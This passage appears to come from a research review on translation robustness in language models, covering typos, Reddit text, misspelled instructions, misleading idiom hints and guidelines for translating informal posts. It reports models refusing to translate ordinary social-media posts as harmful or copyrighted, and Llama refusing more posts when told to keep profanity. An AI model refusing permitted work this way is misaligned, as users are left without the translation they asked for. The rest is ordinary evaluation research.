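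Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues measured the effect of errors on tasks other than translation. They trained nine older models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to label names, and to sort requests by purpose. Averaged over tasks and languages, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points. The loss was around 5 points for judging sentence pairs and under 1 point for sorting requests. The researchers attribute this difference to the sentence pairs being longer and so containing about three times as many errors. The name-labelling test used simulated typos because the Wikipedia collection contained few names.

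Larger models were not always more robust in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the five tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%. The scores of the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both fell by 5.7%.

Typos harmed Gemma models' translations less when the models translated from English than into it. Tower had shown the same pattern with swapped letters, with slopes between −17 and −20 from English and between −26 and −29 into English. This is probably because these models have seen far more English than other languages, including misspelled English, and so recognise English words with typos more easily.

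The main finding, that large language models tolerate typing errors much better than the systems of 2018, almost certainly holds for the models people use now. GPT-3.5 already lost little translation quality in most languages, and it would be surprising if its much stronger successors had become worse at this. The size of the loss in current models is less certain. The largest model Zhao and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about leading commercial models, which still lost accuracy in *Brittlebench*'s multiple-choice tests.

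Zhao and colleagues also left out Korean, so their study doesn't show whether newer models have overcome GPT-3.5's weakness in it. They left out Chinese as well, because people usually type it by entering the sound of a word and picking characters from a list. A slip can then produce a well-formed but wrong character, and a program that scrambles letters can't imitate this.

### Could the models have seen the test sentences?

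FLORES is public, so its sentences may be in the models' training data. If a model has learned the translation of a test sentence, it might reproduce that translation despite the typos and look more robust than it would on new text.

Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CULTIVAR*, looked for signs of this problem using unfamiliar content rather than typing errors. They took 200 FLORES sentences with several names in them and replaced the people, places and other local details with ones from another country. GPT-5.5 drafted the replacements, and people who knew the language and had lived in the country checked them. The sentence structure stays much the same, but the meaning changes, so the English reference changes as well.

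They tested 32 open models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family, on translation into English. The average score fell by only 0.49 BLEU, and most models' scores rose or fell by less than 2 points. Two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X-PPO-7B, dropped much further, by 8.87 and 9.68 points. Both had scored higher on the original sentences than models many times their size.

This looks like overfitting, meaning that the two models had adapted too closely to FLORES. A human check of translations from Chinese supports this interpretation for Seed-X. On sentences about China, Seed-X and Qwen3.5-9B made 21 errors each, but Seed-X scored 41.9 BLEU and Qwen 37.3. However, there was no direct evidence of memorised text. Words that occurred only in the original references seldom appeared in translations of the changed sentences, and they were not much more common in these two models' translations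 than in those of the other models.

For most models, FLORES scores seem to be a fair guide to new sentences of the same kind. Chen and colleagues did not add typos, so their results do not show whether overfitted models also appear more robust to typos. They also used a different part of FLORES than Peters and Martins did.

Scores also varied with the country the sentences were about. Chinese sentences about the United States scored 0.92 BLEU higher than the originals on average, while those about China scored 1.51 lower and those about Singapore 4.29 lower. Small differences are hard to interpret because each version has its own references. But the American and Chinese versions differed in the same direction in the human check, where ten models made 199 errors in the sentences about the United States and 277 in those about China. Most were mistakes in names. An American name in a Chinese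 text already has a known English spelling, whereas a Chinese name has to be spelled out in Latin letters according to its pronunciation. The British sentences had 279 errors, though, so the origin of the names can't be the whole explanation.

### Reddit posts

Michel and Neubig built MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments, to test translation on real informal writing. To find noisy comments in English and French, they kept only those that contained both a word absent from a large body of clean text and a line to which a language model trained on that text assigned a very low probability. They then discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of characters, and paid professionals to translate 15,000 comments in each language. After checking the translations, they kept about 1,000 test items for each translation direction.

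The English test comments have 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times as many as a standard set of news articles. They also have 0.56 grammar errors, 0.29 emojis and 0.24 swear words per 100 words. So even text that Michel and Neubig chose because it was unusual has far fewer misspellings than the lightest condition in the FLORES experiments.

Michel and Neubig argue that translating such text takes more than learning a new subject. A system can learn that "sub" on Reddit means a discussion forum, just as it can learn a medical term. But a word can be misspelled in many ways, and writers also leave out necessary words. Their systems still made many errors of this kind after extra training on Reddit comments.

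The four models Peters and Martins tested ranked in the same order on MTNT as on clean English-to-French text, but the gaps between them were wider.

| Model | FLORES, clean | MTNT |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 77.51 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 79.20 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 80.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 81.33 |

Misspellings can account for very little of the 7.5-point difference between GPT-3.5's two scores. If about 2% of words contain a typo, the typos would lower the score by only 0.1 points, based on GPT-3.5's swap slope. The rest must come from other things, such as slang, missing context or references that are harder to match. COMET may also be less reliable on informal text.

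By the same estimate, misspellings lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points. The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 is 2.7 points wider on MTNT than on FLORES, so misspellings might account for around half of the extra gap. A less robust model may also have learned less slang. Extra training on Reddit comments raised OPUS's score from 77.51 to 79.37, but it could have improved the model's handling of slang, tone and subject matter as well as common misspellings.

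Because the comments have no cleaned versions, MTNT can show which model translates them best, but not how much any particular kind of noise harms translation.

### Does it help to correct the source text first?

Correcting typos with a spellchecker before translation might prevent the damage they cause. Peters and Martins tested two spellcheckers. JamSpell is fast and chooses corrections based on short runs of words. The other, mT5-Large, is a neural model they trained to rewrite misspelled sentences. It can use the whole sentence as context, but it is much slower and sometimes produces content that isn't in the source.

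On FLORES, the benefit of correcting the source text depended on how sensitive the translation model was to errors. When at least half of the English words contained errors, the neural corrector raised OPUS's French translations by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. Correcting clean text did little harm, lowering scores by at most 0.11 points with the neural corrector and by under half a point with JamSpell.

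On the Reddit comments, correction lowered the score of every model:

| Model | Uncorrected | JamSpell | Neural corrector | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 |

The averages combine gains on some sentences with losses on others. With Tower as the translator, the neural corrector improved 29.2% of the sentences and made 34.5% worse. JamSpell improved 9.4% and made 23.8% worse. Both correctors had been trained on other kinds of text, so they could easily mistake a name or slang for a misspelling. Changing "sub" to "sun" in a comment, for instance, would make the translation worse. Because there were so few real misspellings to fix, such mistakes can outweigh the benefit of correction.

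The last column shows the score if someone could always pick the best translation of each sentence. Peters and Martins take the gain of about one point as a sign that better correction could help. This is probably too optimistic, because they picked the best translation using the reference, which a user wouldn't have, and because choosing the highest of three imperfect scores raises the average even if none of the translations is better than the others.

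These experiments used the same older models, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat them. The trend on FLORES suggests that a separate spellchecker would do little to improve a strong current model's translations. A modern language model would probably correct errors better than either of these programs, but a model that can correct the text well may not need the correction to translate it.

### Wrong explanations of idioms

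Errors elsewhere in the prompt can also harm a translation, even when the source text is clean. Some systems look up difficult expressions and add what they find to the prompt as a hint. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong hints. They took 200 sentences with idioms for each of ten translation directions and used a language model to write false explanations. One example was the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon", literally "to Kankkula's well", which is equivalent to the English "down the drain".

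The source text doesn't change in this test, so neither does the correct translation. To score the results, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how faithfully each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3. On samples from three languages, these ratings had correlations of between 0.78 and 0.92 with those of human linguists, whereas COMET managed only 0.32 to 0.57. These are the average results for Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer at once or write out its reasoning first:

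| Hint | Example | Fidelity, no reasoning | Fidelity, with reasoning | COMET, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.4 | 1.5 | 68.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| Correct, words reordered | drain the down | 2.2 | 2.2 | 73.0 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.5 | 1.3 | 67.4 |
| Literal, altered | to Kankkula's house | 1.1 | 0.9 | 65.1 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68.2 |

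Scrambling the words of a correct hint did almost no harm, but a hint with the opposite meaning nearly halved the fidelity score. The COMET score fell only from 68.5 to 68.2, and it was even higher with the opposite hint than with the literal one. An idiom is only a few words of a sentence, so a translation containing "to good use" is still fluent and on topic. Anyone relying on COMET alone would have concluded that the opposite hint was harmless.

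Reasoning made the model more vulnerable to the opposite hint, which lowered fidelity from 1.5 to 0.4 when the model reasoned first and from 1.4 to 0.8 when it did not. Sun and colleagues report that the written reasoning often contradicted the hint, but the translation followed the hint anyway. They suggest that training may have rewarded the model for agreeing with its context. A simpler possibility is that a model given an explanation of an idiom has some reason to treat it as part of the task.

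The comparison with and without reasoning used only one small model, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger reasoning models. But Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, showed similar trends on three of the idiom datasets, so the basic weakness is not confined to small models.

Models relied on hints more when translating from languages with little training data, such as Hindi and Persian, presumably because they had learned fewer of the idioms. Correct hints also help most in these languages, which makes the problem hard to fix. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sentences with opposite hints and correct translations, to teach it to ignore misleading hints. From French to English, its fidelity rose from 0.7 to 1.8 with an opposite hint but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 with a correct one. For Hindi, it rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with an opposite hint and fell from 2.1 to 1.7 with a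 correct one. The model had learned to rely less on all hints instead of learning to distinguish good ones from bad.

### Flawed examples in the prompt

Flawed example translations in a prompt can mislead a model in a similar way. In *Towards a Better Understanding of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Raith (2025) compared the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B with Tower 7B. Raith included two, four or eight example translations in each prompt and damaged them in several ways.

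Pairing source sentences with the translations of different sentences did the most obvious harm. Llama's translations deteriorated quickly as the number of wrong pairs increased. Tower's declined more slowly, especially in languages its developers had trained it to translate. When the examples contained Spanish translations but the instruction asked for English, Llama increasingly answered in Spanish, while Tower's translations into English hardly changed. Labelling the examples with the wrong language made almost no difference to either model, so both evidently relied on the sentences rather than the labels.

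Smaller flaws mattered less, and moving 20% or 40% of the words in the examples to random places had a negligible effect. Typos did more damage, particularly to Llama. Errors in the example translations hurt more than errors in the example source sentences, which agrees with what Raunak and colleagues found for GPT-3.

Errors on both sides of the examples harmed Llama less than errors in the translations alone. Perhaps the model learns to add misspellings when only the translation contains them, but merely to preserve them when the source sentence is misspelled too. Tower, translating from German to English, handled errors on either side well but got substantially worse when they were on both. Raith tested only these two models on damaged examples, and both are now old, so it is unclear which pattern, if either, is typical of current models.

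## When the instruction contains errors, what goes wrong in the output?

A request for a translation may contain misspellings, careless wording or the mistakes of someone still learning English. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues added such errors to the instruction but not to the source text. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all since superseded. Each model translated 500 passages from Czech to Ukrainian, 500 from English to German and 500 from English to Chinese.

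The four instructions came from systems in the 2024 competition at WMT, the main yearly conference on machine translation. One of them reads "Translate this from English to German:", followed by the source text. The table shows how seven types of error change this instruction. The last column is the correlation between translation quality and the similarity of the damaged instruction to the original, averaged over all four instructions. The researchers measured similarity by comparing embeddings.

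| Type of error | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random character errors | "Reaajaky fgo trormm English ttk German::" (extreme) | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from English to German:" | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | (a combination) | 0.65 |
| Realistic misspellings | "Trranslate ti from English too German:" (light); "Tranzlate dhiss from English to German:" (heavy) | 0.49 |
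| Learner's phrasing with misspellings | (a combination) | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | "German version of this pls:" (light); "change lang English -> German:" (heavy) | 0.44 |
| Learner's phrasing | "Make this text in German from English:" | 0.18 |

These figures measure how consistently quality fell as the instruction became less like the original, not how much it fell, so they are only a rough guide to which errors do the most damage. They are also averages, and the correlations varied widely between instructions. For realistic misspellings, the correlation was −0.01 for the instruction in the table and 0.58 to 0.71 for the other three. The low average for learner's phrasing combines three positive correlations with one of −0.67, for an instruction that tended to work better after the simplification.

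Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that models tolerate realistic errors better than random ones because their training data contained real misspellings. The test was lenient in that it never introduced errors into the names of the languages, so it does not show what happens when a user asks for a translation into "Ukranian".

### Why the choice of instruction mattered more

The four instructions gave quite different results even without errors. Most realistic errors made less difference than switching instructions, so a good instruction with a few typos could give better results than a poor one without any.

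The main reason seems to be that models respond differently to the layout of a prompt, which a few misspelled words don't change. One instruction puts headings above the task, the input and the space for the response. GPT-4o-mini did well with it, but the other models tended to copy parts of it into their output, whether or not it contained typos. The plain instruction "Translate the following text from English to German" worked best for two of the small open models but led Gemini to answer in the wrong language more often.

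The two shorter instructions were more resilient to errors overall, probably because the language names and the source text stayed intact and there was little else to damage. The researchers also tried a minimal prompt containing only the label "English:", the source text, and the label "German:", in that order. This prompt is almost impossible to misspell, and it scored reasonably well, but below the best of the full instructions.

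### Extra text around an unchanged translation

To find out why scores fell, Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the lowest-scoring outputs and followed ten passages per language pair through every condition. Each model's translations stayed fairly stable, and the changes were mostly in the text around them. Models wrote "here is your translation", named the target language, repeated the source sentence or paraphrased the instruction.

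Metrics count this text as part of the translation. The earlier meeting example shows how much this can lower the score. The reference is again "the meeting was moved from tuesday to friday", and the German source sentence has eight words.

| Output | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation alone | 100 | 100 |
| "here is the translation", then the correct translation | 61 | 90 |
| The German source sentence, then the correct translation | 44 | 78 |
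| Translation with the two days swapped, nothing added | 58 | 83 |

On both metrics, repeating the source sentence costs more than sending everyone to the meeting on the wrong day.

The finding is based on reading a small set of outputs, without any counts. Damaged instructions also led to longer outputs on average, which supports the finding, but a longer output could still contain a worse translation. A more direct test would extract the translation from each output and score it alone.

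GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Until random errors made the instruction practically unreadable, it added less text and varied its translations more, and a drop in its score was more likely to mean a worse translation. The same drop in another model's score can come from an unwanted introduction instead.

Gemini added the most extra text. It often gave several versions of a translation, or the pronunciation of the Chinese, however many errors the instruction contained. Only its explanations of word choice became more frequent as the errors increased.

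Models often produced a valid translation even when the instruction was nonsense. GPT-4o-mini remarked on the typos and then translated. EuroLLM copied the garbled instruction before its translation, and Llama treated the garbled text as a cipher and "decoded" it as "Fantastical life line gone". The language names and the source text were still legible, which is apparently enough for a model to recognise the task. Errors in the prompt can therefore spoil the form of a model's answer while leaving its ability to translate intact.

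### Errors in the instructions for a grader

The same paper also tested whether misspelled instructions make language models worse at grading translations. GPT-4o-mini scored translations from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, using two instructions. The paper measured how well these scores agreed with human ratings.

Misspellings in the instruction slightly weakened agreement with human ratings when the task was to rank whole translation systems. The correlation between this agreement and the instruction's similarity to its original was 0.71 for one instruction and 0.15 for the other, so the choice of instruction mattered here too. For single passages, the correlations were 0.57 and −0.38. The negative correlation means little, because that instruction gave poor agreement with human ratings of single passages even without errors.

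Whenever GPT-4o-mini did not return a correctly formatted score, the researchers entered a zero, so a sensible grade in the wrong format counted as if the model had judged the translation worthless. As with the translations, some of the measured loss may therefore come from formatting errors rather than poorer judgement.

### Translations into the wrong language

With heavy errors in the instruction, all six models answered in the requested language less often. Researchers call answers in any other language off-target. Answering in Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian is a clear failure, but it may barely lower the COMET score.

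Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, measured this using a commercial system's translations of the same English sentences into several languages. They scored each set against the Ukrainian references, as if it were Ukrainian. The COMET-22 scores below are converted to a 100-point scale.

| Output when the task was English to Ukrainian | COMET |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian translation | 83.2 |
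| Russian translation | 80.7 |
| Chinese translation | 54.0 |
| Unrelated Ukrainian sentence | 47.2 |
| Nothing at all | 32.9 |

COMET's multilingual embeddings are similar for a Russian sentence and its Ukrainian equivalent. If a tenth of a model's Ukrainian outputs came out in Russian, its average COMET score would fall by about 0.25 points, less than the usual half-point threshold. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector and scoring off-target outputs as zero, which would lower the average by about 8 points. This check is even more important for quality estimation, because without a reference COMETKiwi has no information about which language the user wanted.

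Some researchers discard off-target outputs instead. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) did so before comparing scores for sentences with and without such expressions. That is defensible for this comparison, but it would be a mistake in a robustness test. One model in the study, LlaMAX, failed to produce Turkish for 99.89% of the English sentences, so discarding those outputs would leave about one sentence in a thousand on which to evaluate it.

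Automatic metrics can penalize helpful additions far more than they should. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied eight models from the 2024 WMT competition. Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered several translations of a short, ambiguous text and explained when each would fit. It ranked in the top group on an automatic metric for only two of eight target languages, but for six when the researchers excluded every passage on which any model had refused or added text.

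Human annotators also penalised such answers because their guidelines assumed a single translation. Without those passages, Gemini's score for German improved from 2.20 to 1.36 (lower is better). GPT-4 had added almost nothing, and its score stayed at about 1.6.

Part of that penalty was fair. The excluded passages include refusals to translate, which were the most common deviation overall and leave the user without a translation. Most refusals involved social media text. Models refused on the grounds that the content was harmful or copyrighted, or declined to translate links and emojis. A fair evaluation would still count refusals as failures but treat the explained alternatives differently.

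### How common is unwanted text?

In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, using instructions without errors. They had 12 open models each translate 3,000 sentences for each of 22 language pairs, which gave 792,000 outputs for the labels-only prompt alone. They also tested two full instructions. The table shows the share of outputs in which an automatic detector found explanatory text or the wrong language.

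| Model | Labels only | "Translate the following…" | The same, plus "only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.7% | not tested | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A few words in the instruction nearly eliminated the extra text from Gemma and DeepSeek. This helps explain why the choice of instruction mattered so much in the study by Schmidtová and colleagues. It also makes the labels-only prompt a poor choice for models like these, even though it is hard to misspell.

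Qian and Scherrer conclude, probably rightly, that prompting alone cannot guarantee a clean translation, but the last column overstates the remaining problem. The detector searches for phrases such as "if you" and "please", which also occur in clean English translations, so much of the remaining 3% may be false alarms. It also checks the language of the whole output. With the plain instruction, it classed 31.8% of Gemma's outputs as the wrong language, probably because long English commentary outweighed the translations. With the strict instruction, the figure was 0.5%.

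They then had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the unwanted text into patterns, checked them by hand and settled on 12. The shares are rough estimates, grouped here by what the user would receive.

| What the user receives | Patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A translation with commentary | Explanation (33%), cultural note (1%) | 34% |
| Several translations | Alternatives | 15% |
| The source text as well | Bilingual output | 7% |
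| A translation with labels or stray formatting | Introductory sentence (9%), language label (7%), extra punctuation (3%), code block (3%), special formatting (2%), "Translation:" label (1%) | 25% |
| No usable translation | Off-topic reply (12%), wrong language (7%) | 19% |

So the output contains a translation in about four out of five cases, though not necessarily a good one. Extracting it automatically was difficult. The researchers built a test set of 8,800 artificial examples, a quarter of them clean, and 1,100 real outputs with unwanted text. One method splits an output at its line breaks, keeps the line that COMETKiwi rates highest and removes any label. The other asks a language model to extract the translation. The table shows the share of extracted translations that exactly matched the expected text.

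| Method | Labels and formatting | Added content | Both | Already clean | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 83.7% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 89.9% | 17.7% | 15.0% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 57.9% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 59.9% | 51.4% |

Detecting that an output contained unwanted text was much easier, and most methods scored above 95%. An extractor is counted as detecting unwanted text whenever it changes anything in the output. Aya scored 99.7% on the real outputs, all of which needed cleaning, partly because it tends to change every output it is given.

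Exact matching makes extraction look harder than it is. Aya rephrased about 40% of the translations that were already clean, and each rewording counted as a failure even if it was equally good. The very low scores for added content may have a similar cause. GPT-5-mini wrote most of those examples from a clean translation, and its instructions required it to keep the meaning correct but not the exact words. If it reworded the translation, no extractor could have recovered the expected text. Still, an extractor that rewords translations is a bad tool for a robustness test, because it adds its own changes to those the researcher wants to measure.

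### When is added text a flaw?

Whether extra text in the output is a flaw depends on who or what receives it. Suppose a shop's software sends the word "Save" to a model and puts the German answer on a button. "Sure! Here is the translation: Speichern" would break the page, even if the translation is good. But if a person asks how to say "bank" in German, two words and a note on which one means a riverbank are more useful than a single guess.

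Whether an added explanation counts as an error also depends on how the request is worded. One of the instructions that Schmidtová and colleagues used forbids explanations, so adding one is an error even when a person is reading. Another only asks for a translation of the text. They hold that all their instructions state or strongly imply that the model should return only the translation, but this claim is weak for the second instruction.

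A single quality score cannot accommodate these differences. It is better to score the translation and the following of instructions separately, and several recent evaluations do. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, tested 15 models on translation requests with extra conditions, such as using a given list of terms or keeping a data format intact. Software checks the conditions that are either met or not, and a language model grades matters of degree, such as style. The score for each request is

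instruction score = (product of the pass-or-fail checks, each 0 or 1) × (average of the graded conditions, each from 0 to 1).

A broken data file brings the instruction score to zero, even if the style is perfect. This suits automated use, where a program cannot read a broken file at all. A separate learned metric scores the translation. On requests with one condition, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on translation, at 83.6 and 83.3, but Gemini scored higher on instructions, at 92.0 against Gemma's 84.0.

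The gap between translating well and following instructions persists in stronger models. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade outputs from 1 to 5 on both abilities. GPT-5.5 scored at least 4 for translation quality on 94% of its outputs, but at least 4 for following instructions on only 83%. These instructions contained no deliberate errors, so the result does not show how much a typo would widen the gap.

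WMT (2026) does the opposite in its own competition, counting failure to follow an instruction as a translation error. This is reasonable for ranking systems, since a customer who asked for formal German and received informal German did not get what they wanted. In a robustness test, it would hide the cause of a drop in quality. The cause matters because a developer can fix an unwanted introduction with a clearer instruction, while a mistranslation needs a different remedy.

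A robustness test can separate translation quality from instruction following by checking the language of each output, extracting the translation in the same way for the clean and the perturbed instruction, and scoring only the extracted text. Outputs without a usable translation should get a zero rather than be left out of the average. The instruction score then measures whether the model kept to the requested form. If the model adds the same note with and without a typo in the instruction, the typo has done no harm, even if the user didn't want the note.

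## What is a correct translation of non-standard text?

When a test adds artificial typos to a text, the translation should clearly be the same as it would be without them. Informal posts are harder, because the writer may have meant some of the odd spellings. *RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) collects Reddit comments such as "HOW DARE YOU SWEAR IN FRONT OF MY SUN". "SUN" is a mistake for "son", so correcting it in translation repairs the text. But the capitals convey shouting, and a translation in ordinary lower case loses some of the anger.

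Slang, emojis and stretched words such as "sooooo" raise the same question. Correcting them makes a translation easier to read, but it can remove the joke, the mood or the writer's voice.

### One post under four policies

In the invented French post "@lea92 dsl jai raté le match, trooop nul mdr 😂 #CoupeDuMonde", "dsl" is short for "désolé" ("sorry"), "jai" lacks its apostrophe, "trooop nul" means roughly "sooo lame", and "mdr" is the French "lol". Nishimwe and colleagues compared the rules that translators followed in four collections of user-generated content. The table shows each set of rules applied to this post.

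| Collection | What it contains | Translation under its rules |
|---|---|---|
| RoCS-MT | 1,922 Reddit sentences, English into five languages | @lea92 Sorry, I missed the match. So lame, lol 😂 #CoupeDuMonde |
| FooTweets | 4,000 tweets about the 2014 World Cup, English into German | @lea92 sorry I missed the match, sooo lame lol 😂 #CoupeDuMonde |
| MMTC | Tweets in 13 languages, into English | @lea92 sorry I missed the match, sooo lame lol 😂 #WorldCup |
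| PFSMB | French forum and social media posts, into English | @lea92 sry I missed the match, sooo lame lol 😂 #CoupeDuMonde |

A reader would learn the same thing from all four versions. But with the PFSMB version as the reference, the RoCS-MT version scores only 28 BLEU (counting each punctuation mark as a separate token), while changing "missed" to "watched" in the PFSMB version produces a factually wrong translation that scores 73.

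### Five things a translator can do

Nishimwe and colleagues sort the possible treatments into five actions:

- **Normalise:** use the standard form, as when "jai" becomes a correctly spelled "I".
- **Copy:** keep the item unchanged, like the emoji.
- **Transfer:** use an equivalent in the other language, as when "mdr" becomes "lol".
- **Omit:** leave the item out, for instance by dropping the username.
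- **Censor:** replace offensive wording with something milder.

None of the four sets of rules calls for omitting or censoring. Nishimwe and colleagues added these two because language models do them anyway.

They then list twelve features of informal writing and the action each collection prescribes. All four agree on five of them. Translators should correct grammar and spelling, copy emojis, copy usernames and web addresses, and translate open swearing at full strength. The other seven divide them:

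| Feature | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched words | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unusual capitals | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Abbreviations ("u", "gonna") | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | Normalise if natural | Normalise if natural | Transfer | Transfer |
| Hashtags | Copy | Copy | Transfer | Transfer if part of the sentence |
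| Unusual punctuation | Normalise | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Self-censored swearing ("f*ck") | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |

RoCS-MT and PFSMB are the two extremes and disagree on all seven. Normalising self-censored swearing means writing the word out in full, so the policy that standardises most can produce the ruder text.

Some of these differences follow from the collections' purposes. FooTweets was meant for studying sentiment, so its translations needed to keep the mood of the tweets. Bawden and Sagot wanted to score translation systems. They chose standard language because copying the style would force translators to make arbitrary decisions, such as which letter to misspell or how many times to repeat a vowel.

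The translations are less consistent than they appear in the table. The rules for FooTweets and PFSMB did not cover every feature, so Nishimwe and colleagues inferred the missing rules from the translations. It is also hard to tell a translator's error from a deliberate choice. One PFSMB post contains "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). Under the rules, translators should correct spelling, but the reference translation has "plizz".

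### Telling the model which policy to follow

If reference translations follow different rules, a model might score better when its prompt states the rules its references follow. Nishimwe and colleagues tested this with three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Tower 7B, all since superseded. Each model translated posts from all four collections, first without guidelines and then with twelve rules from one collection or another. The baseline was NLLB, which cannot take such instructions.

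The rules had little effect on Tower's translations, which were much the same whichever rules it received. Its COMET score never rose by more than 0.6 points.

With guidelines, Llama's scores fell, by up to 6 points on FooTweets, partly because it refused to translate posts it treated as offensive. Its refusal rate was at most 3% without guidelines but reached 8% on PFSMB and MMTC with them, probably because every set of guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity. Refusals can't explain the whole 6-point drop on FooTweets, though. Llama refused at most 4% of posts there, which would lower the average by at most 4 points even if every refusal scored zero.

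Gemma's largest gain was about 9 COMET points, on MMTC, and most of it came from copying usernames. The French tweets in MMTC have 88 usernames per 100 lines. Without guidelines, Tower's translations also had 88, but Gemma's had only 11. All four sets of guidelines include an instruction to copy usernames, so each of them raised Gemma's score considerably, including those written for other collections. The gain is therefore very weak evidence that Gemma had learned to write in the right style, even though it is eighteen times the usual half-point threshold. It isn't even clear that dropping the usernames was a fault, since a person reading the translation beneath the original tweet can already see them.

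RoCS-MT is a better test of style because its posts contain no usernames, hashtags or web addresses. RoCS-MT's own rules raised Gemma's score by only 0.21 points, well below the threshold. Nishimwe and colleagues conclude that Gemma already writes fairly standard translations by default, which seems right. Rules from the other three collections lowered Gemma's RoCS-MT score, and the PFSMB rules lowered it most.

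This only roughly supports their claim that reference-based scores depend on matching the style of the references, since matching rules gave Gemma its best score on only two of the four collections. On FooTweets, the PFSMB rules worked better. Some of the losses on RoCS-MT may also come from worse translations, because Gemma sometimes repeated a letter endlessly or added swear words that were not in the post when writing informally. The rules are also somewhat confusing, since they require a model to correct spelling but preserve "gooooaaaallll".

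### Higher scores for the wrong reasons

Single translations show what can lie behind a change in score. These are some of Gemma's, without guidelines and with the matching ones:

| What the post means | Without guidelines | With guidelines | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need to even watch the match | "No need to even watch the game" | "[username] no even need to watch the game" | 78.4 → 91.6 |
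| Thomas, please leave Nabila, I'll make you happy | "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila" | "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila" | 63.0 → 68.3 |
| Džeko smiling after the loss, niceeee (into German) | "niceeee", left in English | "nett" ("nice") | 78.3 → 86.7 |
| I had a horrible wake-up (in cruder words) | "I had a rough awakening" | "I had a shitty wake-up" | 72.7 → 73.0 |
| My life is sad now that you point it out | "sad now that you make me realize it" | "sad rn now that you make me notice it" | 85.5 → 79.8 |

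In the first row, the grammar got worse, but the score rose by 13 points because the output now included the username. In the second, Gemma misread "stoplé" as "stopped" both times. A plea for Thomas to leave Nabila became a report that he stopped, but the score still rose by 5 points. A researcher who saw only the scores would think the guidelines had helped with the slang.

The German example is an improvement because "nett" is at least a German word. But the FooTweets rules require keeping stretched letters and copying hashtags, and Gemma wrote a plain "nett" and translated "#WorldCup". A higher COMET score therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the rules, and the score doesn't reliably rise when it does. In the fourth row, restoring the crude wording brought the translation closer to the reference in tone but barely changed the score.

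The drop in the last score is justified because "rn" means "right now", so the translation has "now" twice. Nishimwe and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often each problem occurs.

### Should noisy input give clean output?

In *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data*, Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023) take the much simpler view that a good system should turn a noisy source text into a clean translation. The human translations in MTNT, Michel and Neubig's collection of Reddit comments, often keep the noise. One translates a French cry of "REEEEEEEEE" as "REEEEEE". Bolding and colleagues consider this undesirable, so they had GPT-3.5 clean the reference translations and called the result C-MTNT.

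Their broad definition of noise includes misspellings and bad grammar, but also slang, dialect, Reddit jargon, swearing and switching between languages. One example in their prompt turns the French for "I'm sooooo happyyyy!!" into a plain "I'm so happy!" and drops the emoji. In the French references, the best of their three cleaning methods cut spelling and grammar errors from 7.1 to 0.6 per 100 tokens, and swear words from 5.5 to 0.5. English swearing hardly changed. Under the rules of all four collections above, removing swear words would be a mistake.

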